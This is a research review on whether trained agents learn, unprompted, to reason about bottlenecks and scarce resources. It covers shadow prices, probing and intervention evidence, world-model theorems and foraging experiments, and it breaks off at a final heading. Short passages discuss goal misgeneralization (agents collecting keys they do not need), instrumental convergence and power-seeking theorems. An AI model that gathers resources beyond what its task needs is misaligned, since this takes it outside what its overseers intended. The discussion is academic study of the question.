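# Do trained agents spontaneously learn to reason about bottlenecks and scarce resources?

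## What counts as reasoning about bottlenecks and scarce resources, and as learning it unprompted?

Most tasks have limits. Some are bottlenecks, such as a door that every path to the exit goes through, and others are scarce resources, such as fuel, money or time that may run out before the work is finished. People who plan well tend to find these limits early and arrange the rest of the plan around them. An artificial agent, meaning a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, faces the same limits, and researchers can train it to respect them by rewarding it for staying within a budget. It is less clear what an agent learns when training rewards only success at the task. It might learn to keep track of what is scarce and what every route requires, because this helps it succeed, or it might succeed through habits that happen to suit the situations it trained on.

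Evidence on this question comes from several research communities, whose terminology is sometimes inconsistent. "Bottleneck", for example, has at least two common meanings. The experiments also differ greatly in how much help agents got during training.

### Agents, and how researchers look inside them

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from rewards. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to states. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of RL over long timescales, give the standard aim: find the policy with the highest expected return, where

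G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The formula has no term for keys, fuel or flour, so an agent that learns to handle them well does so because this raised the return.

Developers, by contrast, first train language models to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of human writing, a stage called pretraining, and then train them further, often with RL. A language model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result comes back as text. The agent's resources are usually steps, money, calls to outside services, or tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

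A network turns each input into activations, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. A probe is a small model that researchers train to estimate some quantity from those numbers. The simplest probe computes ŷ = Wh + b, where h is the list of activations, ŷ is the estimate (for example, of the fuel left), and W and b come from fitting the probe to labelled examples. In an intervention, researchers change the activations to see whether the network then behaves differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Researchers can erase the direction in the activations that a probe reads, copy activations from one run into another, or add a vector that pushes the network towards a different value.

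### Bottlenecks, scarcity and shadow prices

A bottleneck is a state or step that all, or nearly all, routes to a goal must pass through. Klissarov and colleagues give two examples: the doorway between two rooms, and the key that a video game player needs before the rest of the game opens up. "Nearly all" allows for degrees, and graph theory offers a measure of them. Draw each state as a point and link two points when a single action leads from one to the other. The betweenness of a state v is then

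b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that go through v, and the sum runs over all pairs of other states. A doorway scores high because every path from one room to the other uses it. A corner of a room scores close to zero. Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes plans from formal descriptions of a problem, has an exact version of the idea in the landmark, a fact that must hold at some point in every valid plan.

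Much of the RL literature on bottlenecks concerns algorithms designed to find them. These algorithms build a graph of states, compute a measure like betweenness, and set the high-scoring states as subgoals. Such an agent handles bottlenecks well because its designers programmed it to look for them, so its success is poor evidence about what ordinary training produces.

In business, people also use "bottleneck" for the machine or material that holds back output. This sense concerns amounts, and the mathematics of optimisation has clearer terms for it. A resource is scarce if having more of it would improve the result an agent can achieve. A constraint is taut if loosening it would improve the best achievable result, and slack if it would not. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a trip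 to buy groceries. The shopper has a full calendar but a dozen stores to choose from, so time is taut and location is slack. It makes sense to find a free hour first and then pick a nearby store.

The shadow price measures how tight a resource constraint is. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes on linear programming, defines it as how much the best achievable result changes with one additional unit of the resource. If the constraint is slack, the shadow price is zero.

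Suppose a bakery has 10 oven hours and 30 kg of flour. A loaf of bread takes 1 oven hour and 2 kg of flour and earns 4. A cake takes 2 oven hours and 1 kg of flour and earns 6. Cake earns more per item, but bread earns more per oven hour (4 against 3), and oven time runs out before flour does. The best plan is 10 loaves, which fill the oven, use 20 kg of flour and earn 40. One more oven hour would be worth 4 because it would allow one more loaf, while more flour would be worth nothing because 10 kg is already left over.

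If the flour is cut to 10 kg, the bakery can no longer make ten loaves, and the best plan uses all the oven time and all the flour. With b loaves and c cakes, that means b + 2c = 10 for oven hours and 2b + c = 10 for flour, so b and c are both 3⅓ (if the bakery can make part of a batch) and earnings are 33⅓. With an extra oven hour, the best plan is 3 loaves and 4 cakes, which earn 36, so the hour is worth 8/3. With an extra kilogram of flour instead, it is 4 loaves and 3 cakes, which earn 34, so the kilogram is worth 2/3. With only 4 kg of flour, the bakery should make 4 cakes and leave the oven idle for two hours.

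| Flour | Best plan | Earnings | Worth of an extra oven hour | Worth of an extra kg of flour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kg | 10 loaves | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 kg | 3⅓ loaves, 3⅓ cakes | 33⅓ | 8/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 kg | 4 cakes | 24 | 0 | 6 |

The recipes, selling prices and number of oven hours stay the same. Only the flour supply changes, and the value of an extra oven hour drops from 4 to 0. A resource's value therefore depends on the situation, and an agent that assigns a fixed value to oven time will be right only on some days.

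Shadow prices can also be used to evaluate a new option without solving the whole problem again, as the Waterloo notes do when deciding whether a factory should add a product. Suppose the bakery considers a tart that takes 1 hour and 1 kg of flour and earns 3.5. With 30 kg of flour available, the resources the tart uses are worth 4, so the bakery should not make it. With 10 kg, they are worth 8/3 + 2/3, or 3⅓, so it should. With 4 kg, they are worth 6, so it should not. The choices of an agent that reasons about scarcity have to shift roughly as the shadow prices do, but the agent need not do this arithmetic or contain anything like a list of prices.

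The bakery plans its day all at once, but most agents spend as they go and have to compare what is left with what the task still needs. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of language model agents, uses the term budget awareness for the ability to estimate, partway through a task, how much budget remains and whether the agent can still finish. An agent needs this estimate to decide whether to give up on a hopeless task, ask for more budget, or divide what remains among the parts still to do. In the full sense, budget awareness also includes acting on the estimate.

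### Degrees of targeting

Training can ask for this skill more or less directly. Four degrees of targeting cover most of the published experiments.

| Degree | Role of the resource in training | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No incentive | It has no effect on reward | The baker earns a fixed wage and the flour never runs out |
| (b) Success only | It affects reward only through success at the task | The baker keeps the takings and has to work out how much flour is left |
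| (c) Displayed limit | As in (b), and the agent also sees the remaining amount | The baker keeps the takings, and a scale shows the flour left |
| (d) Direct penalty | Training penalises overspending | The baker also pays a fine for each kilogram above an allowance |

The fair test of spontaneous learning is to reward an agent only for success, for example for opening chests that need keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that in one such game, keys are valuable only as a means to open chests. If the agent comes to treat keys according to how many it needs, it has learned to do so from the structure of the task.

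Learning about a resource without any incentive is in a sense more spontaneous than learning about it because it helps, but networks pick up a good deal that they never use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from these networks with about 80 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50, and did about as well as on networks trained on mixed tenses. If an agent encodes a resource that is irrelevant to its task, that too could be information it never uses.

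When an agent is shown its limit, learning to work within it counts only partly as unprompted. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment where AI agents carry out machine learning research, every service call reports its cost, the agent can look up its balance at any time, and its paid operations stop when the money runs out. Nobody tells the agent how to divide the budget between generating data, training models and evaluating them. But the designers have already identified the quantity that matters and track it for the agent, which only has to learn how to use the number. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) gives more help. During the first part of training, a search agent sees its total, used and remaining budget at the start of each turn, along with prompts to consider whether another search is worthwhile given the budget. The researchers later remove both, so the finished agent works without a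 display, but it received explicit instruction during training.

Learning does not count as spontaneous if the reward directly penalizes exceeding a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) builds the budget into the reward and reports that agents then succeed within their limits more often. This shows that agents can learn to work within a budget, but not whether they would have learned to do so without that reward.

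Time is hard to classify in this scheme. The discount factor γ makes rewards worth less the later they arrive, so most RL agents are under some direct pressure to hurry, whatever the task. An agent that takes short routes may therefore have learned nothing about time as a limited resource.

Unprompted learning is harder to identify in language models, because their pretraining text already contains many examples of people budgeting and rationing, as well as textbooks on shadow prices. A model that saves its final search for the hardest question may have learned to do so from reward during RL, or it may equally be continuing a pattern from that text. Ravichander and colleagues saw a small version of this effect in networks that normally started with word representations pretrained on a large body of text. When the networks started with random representations instead, the tense probe's accuracy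 dropped from 84 to 60 percent in one design and from 82 to 61 in another. Most of the probe's above-chance accuracy therefore came from the pretrained representations rather than the task. Those networks were tiny by current standards, and today's models bring far more from pretraining.

For many practical purposes, it hardly matters whether an agent picked up resource tracking from text or learned it by being rewarded for success. The origin does matter for the claim that the pressure to succeed is enough to produce resource tracking. The cleanest tests of that claim use agents never trained on text. For language models, the nearest substitute is to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning that rewards only success, with no mention of budgets in the prompt.

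### Four standards of evidence

Claims that an agent tracks a limit rest on four kinds of evidence, which rise in strength:

1. Behaviour: the agent acts differently when the resource becomes scarcer.
2. Decoding: a probe can read the quantity from the agent's activations.
3. Intervention: changing the representation of the quantity changes what the agent does.
4. Transfer: the skill carries over to new goals and to levels of scarcity that training did not include.

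Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread. An agent that always collects keys seems to reason about scarcity in mazes with few keys and many locked chests, because it heads straight for the scarce item. It even seems to respond to the supply, since with fewer keys it finishes collecting sooner and turns to the chests. Yet it values a key the same whether it holds none or ten. A behavioural test can tell this habit from valuing keys by their scarcity only where the two lead to different actions, as they do when keys are plentiful. In the maze game of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents in levels with plentiful keys went out of their way for keys they had no use for. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes that levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely separate an agent that wants chests from one that also wants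 keys for their own sake, while levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly do.

A habit of this sort can reflect narrow training more than an inability to learn. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a game in which agents gather apples and collect shields that protect against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which were long enough for agents to encounter situations without monsters, removed almost all of the difference.

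Looking inside the network helps to rule out habits, but decoding can also mislead. If the remaining budget appears on the screen or in the prompt, a probe will find it in the activations whether or not the agent uses it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studies an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They measured how much better probes trained on the agent's activations did than probes trained on the raw picture of the board. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the probe has to learn random labels. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to memorise and is little evidence about the network.

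Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this with object counts, which are similar to a stock of supplies. They trained an image network to count from one to ten objects, which it did without error, and then copied activations between images with different counts. In the last layers, probes on the image patches containing objects read the total with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying those patches' activations had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes on the object patches did poorly, yet copying a single patch's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, so someone using only probes would have picked the wrong part of the network.

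Intervention is stronger evidence than decoding because a probe can accurately decode information that matters little to the task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this point to earlier work on language models, in which researchers tested it by erasing the information a probe had found. Bush and colleagues applied the same reasoning to an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent behaved like a planner, for instance by doing better with extra computation, but complex learned heuristics could also have produced that behaviour. So they probed for plans, then altered the plans to see whether the agent followed the altered versions. Interventions can also mislead, mainly by giving false negatives. Barez and colleagues warn that erasing a quantity may change nothing because the network holds a second copy or reaches the same answer another way.

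Transfer tests whether the agent has learned the limit itself or a routine for one goal. johnswentworth argues that useful shortcuts in planning tend to depend on the environment and only weakly on the goal. For example, a person with little free time does well to pick the time slot first, whether the plan is a meeting, a workout or a holiday. An agent that has learned what is scarce in its environment should therefore cope when the goal changes. In the bakery, the tart tests transfer to a new goal, and the 4 kg day tests transfer to a new level of scarcity if training never went below 10 kg. A set of memorised responses would fail both. Researchers can run these tests without opening the network, so an agent may pass while its internal workings remain unknown. Transfer ranks highest because it rules out the most rival explanations, and it is most convincing together with an intervention.

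The strength of the evidence is separate from how directly training targeted the skill. The agents in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* kept much of their advantage at budget sizes not included in training, which is a form of transfer, but they were trained with a reward that targeted budget awareness. The past-tense networks had no such incentive, but the only evidence from them is decoding. An experiment fully tests spontaneous learning only if training rewards success alone and the evidence comes from intervention or transfer.

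## Why might training produce this skill without asking for it?

There are two arguments that an agent rewarded only for success will learn to track what is scarce. johnswentworth's is based on what makes planning efficient, and the other, a set of recent theorems, is based on what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at many different goals. Both have gaps, which help show what to look for in experiments.

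### Planning around constraints

johnswentworth uses "general-purpose search" for any process that takes a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that serves it well. The crudest way to search is to make up complete plans and throw out the bad ones, which becomes hopeless as plans grow. If a plan involves ten choices, and only one option in ten is acceptable at each, a random plan works once in ten billion tries. Guessing is fine for small problems, as johnswentworth points out in reply to a reader, so an efficient planner spends most of its effort breaking a big problem into small ones.

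Constraints let a planner narrow the options without comparing whole plans. For example, a shopper with a full calendar can start with the calendar and rule out most of the week at once. Frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, which favours a free hour just before going home. The shopper can work out details such as the exact route later.

Looking for a free hour while ignoring everything else is an example of relaxation, in which a planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, dropping the walls leaves a straight line from any point to the exit. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, can use the length of that line to estimate the remaining distance, and it first explores the places where the distance covered plus the estimate is smallest. Relaxation is a general way to produce heuristics, the rules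 of thumb that steer a search, so a planner that can relax problems does not have to learn new heuristics for every task.

Some relaxations are much better than others. A shopper who considered only location would pick the nearest store and then have no time to go there. To plan the grocery trip, the shopper has to keep the tight constraint, time, and drop the loose one, location. That requires telling them apart, which is why the argument leads to reasoning about scarcity. But an agent could also plan fairly well with heuristics that leave out the tightest constraint. For example, straight-line distance ignores the walls that make a maze hard, yet it still speeds up the search in many mazes.

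### The same limits for many goals

A heuristic about scarce time is more useful to an agent if time stays scarce when the goal changes. johnswentworth expects this because physical laws, human laws, money and travel speed constrain people whatever their goals. A second reason is that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities. For example, a household's purchases affect one another mainly through the bank balance.

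johnswentworth also holds that the same few constraints will very often be the ones that limit progress, and bases this on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources. Theorems on power-seeking make part of this thesis precise, though critics dispute how far they reach.

tailcalled (2022), in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, goes further and treats shared intermediate steps as the reason why any method of thinking can be general. The argument begins with the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which every algorithm does equally well when averaged over all conceivable tasks. A calculator does well on an arithmetic test that gives a point for each right answer, and exactly as badly on one that takes a point away. General methods exist only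 because real tasks are far from a random sample of conceivable ones. They share subtasks, such as doing sums correctly, and a method that handles a common subtask is useful again and again. Acquiring and keeping resources is one of the most common, so tailcalled expects almost any highly capable system to be good at it.

Logan Zoellner objected in a comment that general intelligence depends on the simplicity of the world and has little to do with shared subgoals. Zoellner's example was a program that has to both factor large numbers and play Go. It has no resources to gather, but Zoellner argued that a program favouring simple hypotheses would still beat one that tries algorithms at random. tailcalled replied that Go has many recurring subproblems, that factoring shares almost none of them, and that people use separate algorithms for the two. Computing power is the one thing both tasks clearly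 need. On either view, skill with a resource should spread only among tasks that use that resource.

Gathering resources is also different from tracking scarcity. The agent that always collects keys acquires them well but judges poorly how many it needs. An agent that reasons about scarcity should stop collecting them once it has enough. Erik Jenner, another commenter, explained that the two can be hard to tell apart because a hard task requires gathering some resources, but an optimiser may gather far more, since each addition makes success slightly more likely. In the terms of the bakery example, a shadow price rarely falls to zero when the future is uncertain, so keeping a modest reserve doesn't show that an agent is acting out of blind habit.

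The claim that the same few constraints keep mattering is plausible for human life, where money and time stay short for years. johnswentworth supports it with everyday examples but no measurements, and the bakery is a small counterexample, since reducing the flour supply made flour the tight constraint instead of the oven. The essay allows for an agent that works out new heuristics for each problem, for example by relaxation, and for one that stores heuristics suited to its environment, such as "see to the oven first". Both can handle a new goal while conditions stay the same, but only the first will cope when a different resource becomes scarce.

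### Compact solutions and varied training

Heuristics about scarce things are useful, but that does not mean training will find them. johnswentworth argues that training favors compact solutions. If a solution needs only some of a network's parameters, the rest can take almost any value, so a larger share of all possible settings implements that solution and training is more likely to land on it. When the training problems are varied, a few general procedures need fewer parameters than many special ones. Search is also recursive. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for one to Sacramento, and one procedure that accepts any destination is more compact than a separate procedure for each.

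In the comments, Ivan Vendrov disputed the step about compactness. Standard training often includes weight decay, which pushes all parameters towards zero. According to Vendrov, this yields networks with small weights, which is different from having a short description. Vendrov added that if most parameters were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but attempts at the time managed about 2 before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two properties may be closely related. In Bushnaq's unfinished analysis, networks with fewer independent features sit in broader regions of good parameter settings. A region can be broad in directions that mix many parameters, in which case no single parameter can be removed.

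They did not settle the matter, but Vendrov became more inclined to expect search inside trained networks, because general ways of producing heuristics would be so useful. Vendrov also thought the point about search calling on itself applied only to networks that feed their output back in, and so not to the language models of 2022. Current models write long chains of reasoning and read them back as they go, so that reservation is now much weaker.

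Variety in training may matter more than compactness. Thane Ruthenis commented that agents in the real world often face situations they have never met, so they cannot have memorised a response, and that this puts direct pressure on them to become general. johnswentworth agreed that the essay had missed this. The same reasoning implies that agents trained on a narrow range of situations don't need to become general. If the bakery opens every day with 30 kg of flour, "bake ten loaves" is a perfect policy, and the baker can follow it without knowing what flour is worth.

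*Physics of RL*, an essay on how RL spreads habits of thought, uses a mathematical toy model that gives some idea of how varied training might need to be to produce a general skill. In each training environment, the simulated agent can succeed through either a general pattern of reasoning or a local skill that works mainly there. The agent improves faster at whichever it uses more. With a single environment, the local skill often wins, unless the general pattern starts out more effective or improves quickly enough to overtake it. With more environments, practicing the general pattern in one helps in the others, and past a critical number of environments the general pattern takes over. The rarer the general pattern is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

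The essay's example of a general pattern is reasoning about how to obtain reward, but a footnote extends the analysis to any pattern that helps in enough environments, which would include tracking scarce supplies. The result depends on the generous assumptions that the general pattern gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. The model also leaves out the effort that reasoning takes. One commenter noted that if the agent needs the local skill anyway, adding general reasoning may not help enough to justify that effort.

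Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework for measuring such pressures. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers test them with measurements.

A trait can also spread without causing success if it tends to accompany it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated policy. Its reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality, and the researchers varied how closely an unrelated trait correlated with that quality. Although the reward function was the same in every run, traits with a positive correlation became more common and traits with a negative one became rarer. Attention to scarce supplies might spread this way without anyone rewarding it. The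 habit of grabbing every key might too, since it also accompanies success wherever keys are short. This kind of selection cannot separate the two until training includes situations where grabbing every key lowers the reward.

### What success at many goals requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent competent at enough goals must have a world model, which they define as an estimate of the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume nothing about how training works.

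The proof requires an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, whose probabilities never change and in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state in full and does not act at random. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and the depth n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. Competence means that the agent achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate contained in the agent's policy, then

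|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses bets offered to the agent. Suppose a lock opens on some fraction of tries. The agent gets a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: the lock opens at most k times in a series of tries, or it opens more than k times. The agent must commit to one with its first action, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. The lock's success rate can be inferred from the value of k at which the agent switches its choice. For a lock that opens 70 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of depth 101 must have the rate right to within about 7 percentage points.

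Richens and colleagues also prove that no such result holds for agents that care only about the next step, because such an agent can be optimal without any information about probabilities. In experiments with randomly generated 20-state environments, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption of competence. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as goal depth increased, at about the predicted rate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to partly hidden environments, and requires competence at fewer kinds of goal.

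The original theorem assumes that every state stays reachable, so among scarce resources it covers only those that the agent can replenish. Fuel that can't be replaced breaks this assumption, because no action leads from an empty tank back to a full one.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a result about memory that does not need this assumption. It applies when two histories end in the same observation but call for different decisions. Imagine a truck with no fuel gauge at a crossroads, and an agent that has to bet on whether the truck will reach the next town. With a full tank it gets there 90 percent of the time, and with a nearly empty one 10 percent. An agent that remembers how far it has driven can win 90 percent of its bets. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both, so it wins half, a shortfall of 44 percent. In general,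 the average shortfall R satisfies

R ≥ q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

where γ is how far the two probabilities lie from one half (0.4 for the truck) and q is how often the agent faces a pair of this kind that it cannot tell apart. An agent with a smaller shortfall must be keeping track of the fuel in some form.

If every bet concerns the same trip, the agent needs to record only whether it has enough, not how many litres it has. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this type can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. A related result covers agents that face a mixture of conditions. In the bakery, the tart was worth making with 10 kg of flour but not with 30 kg or 4 kg. A baker who faces all three kinds of day and cannot see into the flour bin can avoid repeated losses only by remembering which kind of day it is.

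Nayebi also shows that two agents that succeed on the same tests will draw the same distinctions between histories, provided that neither stores distinctions it doesn't need. Real networks often store unneeded distinctions, like the ones that tracked tense for no benefit.

These theorems bear closely on the question about scarce resources, but much less on bottlenecks. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a table of single steps. Its entry for a doorway might record that moving east leads into the next room with probability 0.95, and the entry for a spot in the middle of the room has the same form. The doorway is a bottleneck because of how all the routes run through the building. The table contains the information needed to work this out, but doing so takes further computation, like the sum over shortest paths that defines betweenness. Shadow prices are also absent from the table,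 since they depend on the current stock and the goal. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The model may also be inaccurate where it matters. The error bound allows large relative errors for rare events, so an agent may know little about a gate that opens once in a thousand tries. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that guarantees covering all goals at once cannot distinguish failures at critical bottlenecks from failures that hardly matter. It shows that an agent's performance implies an accurate model only of the particular transitions on which the agent does well.

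In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, an agent planned routes through a 625-state maze using an incomplete model. It reliably fetched a key and opened a door, but when it had to find a pen and write on paper, it wandered and got stuck in loops. The researchers had deliberately placed the key and door where the model was accurate, and the pen and paper where their test could not confirm that it was. The experiment shows that plans depend on the model's accuracy at the steps they pass through, but it does not show whether ordinary training concentrates accuracy there. Lu and colleagues advise training harder on suspected bottlenecks, which would be unnecessary if agents reliably did this unprompted.

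Some theories hold that uncertain supplies of food or other resources drove the evolution of human planning. Richens and colleagues conclude that such theories may be unnecessary if simple either-or goals are enough to force an agent to learn a world model. Artificial agents, too, could gain much of the knowledge needed to reason about scarcity from training that involves no scarce resources.

### Acting as if one knew the prices

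An agent can handle scarcity perfectly without reasoning about it. By definition, an optimal policy makes the choices that follow from correct shadow prices, but it can do so from a list of what to bake with each amount of flour, such as ten loaves with 30 kg and four cakes with 4 kg. Similarly, foraging animals may leave a dwindling patch of food at about the optimal time given by the marginal value theorem without calculating anything.

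In many RL agents there is something in between. During training they learn a value function V, an estimate of the return to expect from each state. The worth of one more oven hour is then the difference between two of its values,

V(11 hours, 30 kg) − V(10 hours, 30 kg) = 44 − 40 = 4

which matches the shadow price from the bakery. An agent with an accurate value function therefore contains the price implicitly, even if it never performs the subtraction and no part of the network stands for a price. A researcher who probed for a price and found none could not conclude that the agent ignores scarcity.

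### Predictions

Taken together, the arguments give five predictions that experiments can check. Some have much better support than others.

1. The skill appears when training rewards success alone, degree (b). Agents should come to value a supply by how much they need. If agents go on hoarding after long training in which supplies varied and hoarding was costly, the prediction fails.

2. Behaviour adjusts when scarcity changes. The agent should stop collecting once it has enough, and turn to a different resource when that one becomes the limit. An agent with stored heuristics would fail this test even if johnswentworth is right about everything else.

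3. Researchers can find the relevant quantity inside the network, and changing it changes what the agent does. Nayebi's theorem supports this for hidden supplies that affect the right decision, though the agent may store only a coarse version. None of the theorems predicts an explicit marker for bottlenecks.

4. The skill transfers to new goals in the same environment. johnswentworth's argument depends on this more than any other does, because it assumes that limits belong to the environment. It gives less reason to expect transfer to an environment whose limits are different.

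5. The skill grows with general capability and with the variety of training. The theorems demand more accurate models from agents that fail less and pursue longer goals, while the toy model ties general reasoning to the number of environments. Experiments should vary the two separately, since a more capable agent trained on one unchanging task could simply memorise it better.

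## Do reinforcement learning agents value a resource by how scarce it is?

The most direct tests of whether agents adjust to scarcity use small simulated worlds where reinforcement learning agents gather food, keys, shields or wood. These agents were not trained on text, so anything they learned about scarcity came from training in those worlds. Some learned to treat a resource differently when it was scarce, while others kept collecting it after it had become plentiful or useless.

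### When to leave a patch of food

Foraging has a known optimal strategy to compare agents with. A forager feeds in patches that run down as it eats, and it eats nothing while travelling to a fresh one. According to the ecologist Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, the forager should leave when its rate of intake in the current patch falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

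Suppose that all patches are alike, that a fresh one pays 1 per step, and that the pay on the nth step in a patch is e^(−0.01n). After n steps the forager has earned about 100(1 − e^(−0.01n)). If each trip to a fresh patch takes t steps, its average over a full cycle of travelling and feeding is

R = 100(1 − e^(−0.01n)) / (n + t)

While the next step in the patch pays more than R, staying raises the average. Once it pays less, staying lowers it. R is therefore highest when e^(−0.01n) = R, which rearranges to

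0.01(n + t) = e^(0.01n) − 1

The forager should leave the patch after about 86 steps if travel takes 50 steps, and after about 115 if travel takes 100.

The scarce resource in this problem is time, and R is its shadow price, since one more step in a long day of foraging is worth about R. A step is worth 0.42 of what a fresh patch yields when travel takes 50 steps, and 0.32 when it takes 100. When patches are far apart, food is scarcer overall and the forager gets less of it per step, so it should deplete each patch further before moving on. If patches differ in richness, the forager should stay longer in the rich ones and leave every patch when intake falls to the same rate.

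Total earnings are a poor test of whether an agent follows this rule. A forager that always stayed 100 steps, whatever the distance, would lose less than 1 percent of the best possible income in either case. To tell whether an agent responds to scarcity, researchers have to look at when it leaves.

### Agents that learned to forage

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 agents on a problem of this kind. The world was a flat square, 32 metres on a side, with two half-spheres as patches. An agent earned reward on every step inside a patch and none outside, and the reward decayed as in the formula above. When the agent entered one patch, the other's reward returned to its full level. Episodes lasted 3,600 steps. The researchers placed the patches a random distance apart, between 5 and 12 metres, in each training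 episode, then tested the agents at distances of 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres.

The agents learned to leave patches before they were empty and to travel for dozens of steps without reward. They also stayed in a patch 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between patches. Great tits, starlings and other animals show the same pattern.

On average, the agents left a patch after 121.7 steps and travelled for 57.7. For a trip of that length, the formula gives a stay of about 91 steps, so they stayed roughly 30 steps too long. Wispinski and colleagues report a smaller overstay, 15.8 steps, because they used a different benchmark. They calculated when a patch's reward per step would fall to the average that each agent actually earned. Overstaying or wandering lowers that average, which makes the benchmark later and the agent appear closer to the optimum.

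Much of the overstaying may come from the discount factor γ. An agent deciding whether to leave compares a small reward now with a larger one several dozen steps away, and discounting reduces the value of the later one. Wispinski and colleagues tested this by training three agents at each of four discount factors. Agents with a γ closer to 1, which discount less, came closer to the undiscounted optimum, overstaying by about 2.8 fewer steps for each 0.001 increase in γ.

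The researchers then calculated a separate optimum for each discount factor. They simulated an agent that could either stay for one more step or leave at once, added up the discounted rewards over the next 5,000 steps, and found the point at which the two choices gave equal totals. Against these optima, the average gap fell to 0.9 steps, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But this average combines errors in opposite directions, because the agents stayed too long when patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early when they were 12 metres apart. They stayed longer as the distance grew, but the increase was smaller than optimal.

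In most tasks, discounting encourages agents to hurry, but in foraging it encourages them to stay in a patch longer. An agent that discounts future rewards prefers the food in front of it to food it must travel to reach, so discounting cannot explain why these agents left a patch that still yielded food.

However, the task was easier than it might appear, because each patch faded from white to black in proportion to the drop in its reward. The agent also received its last reward as an input, so it did not need to remember how long it had been feeding. Its sensor measured the distance to whatever was in view, which could include the other patch. The starting reward and the rate of decay never changed. An agent could therefore do well by learning how dark to let a patch become before leaving, and by waiting for a darker shade when the other patch was farther away. This strategy adjusts to scarcity,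 but it does not require the agent to calculate the average reward rate in the theorem.

### Signs of a decision inside the network

Wispinski and colleagues also looked at the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next. They were guided by evidence accumulation, a theory of how animals decide to leave a patch. In this theory, a signal in the brain builds up during the visit and the animal leaves when it reaches a threshold, so the animal leaves earlier if the signal rises faster or the threshold is lower. Recordings from the cingulate cortex of monkeys fit this account.

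Some memory units behaved similarly in one agent that the researchers followed through 3,790 patch visits. At a given patch distance, one example unit's activity climbed faster during visits that ended early. When patches were further apart, it climbed at about the same speed but covered a larger range before the agent left, as if the threshold for leaving had moved up. In monkeys, both the speed and the range change with travel time.

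These relationships are weak. The correlation between the speed of the climb and how late the agent left was −0.12 at the step the researchers reported, and the correlation between the range and patch distance was 0.25. The researchers also selected this unit from a layer of 256 because it showed the effect. They did not test whether changing its activity would change when the agent left, and they caution that neither their agents nor animals necessarily decide this way. By the standards of evidence set out earlier, the behaviour is well established but the mechanism is not.

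### Does foraging well require a world model?

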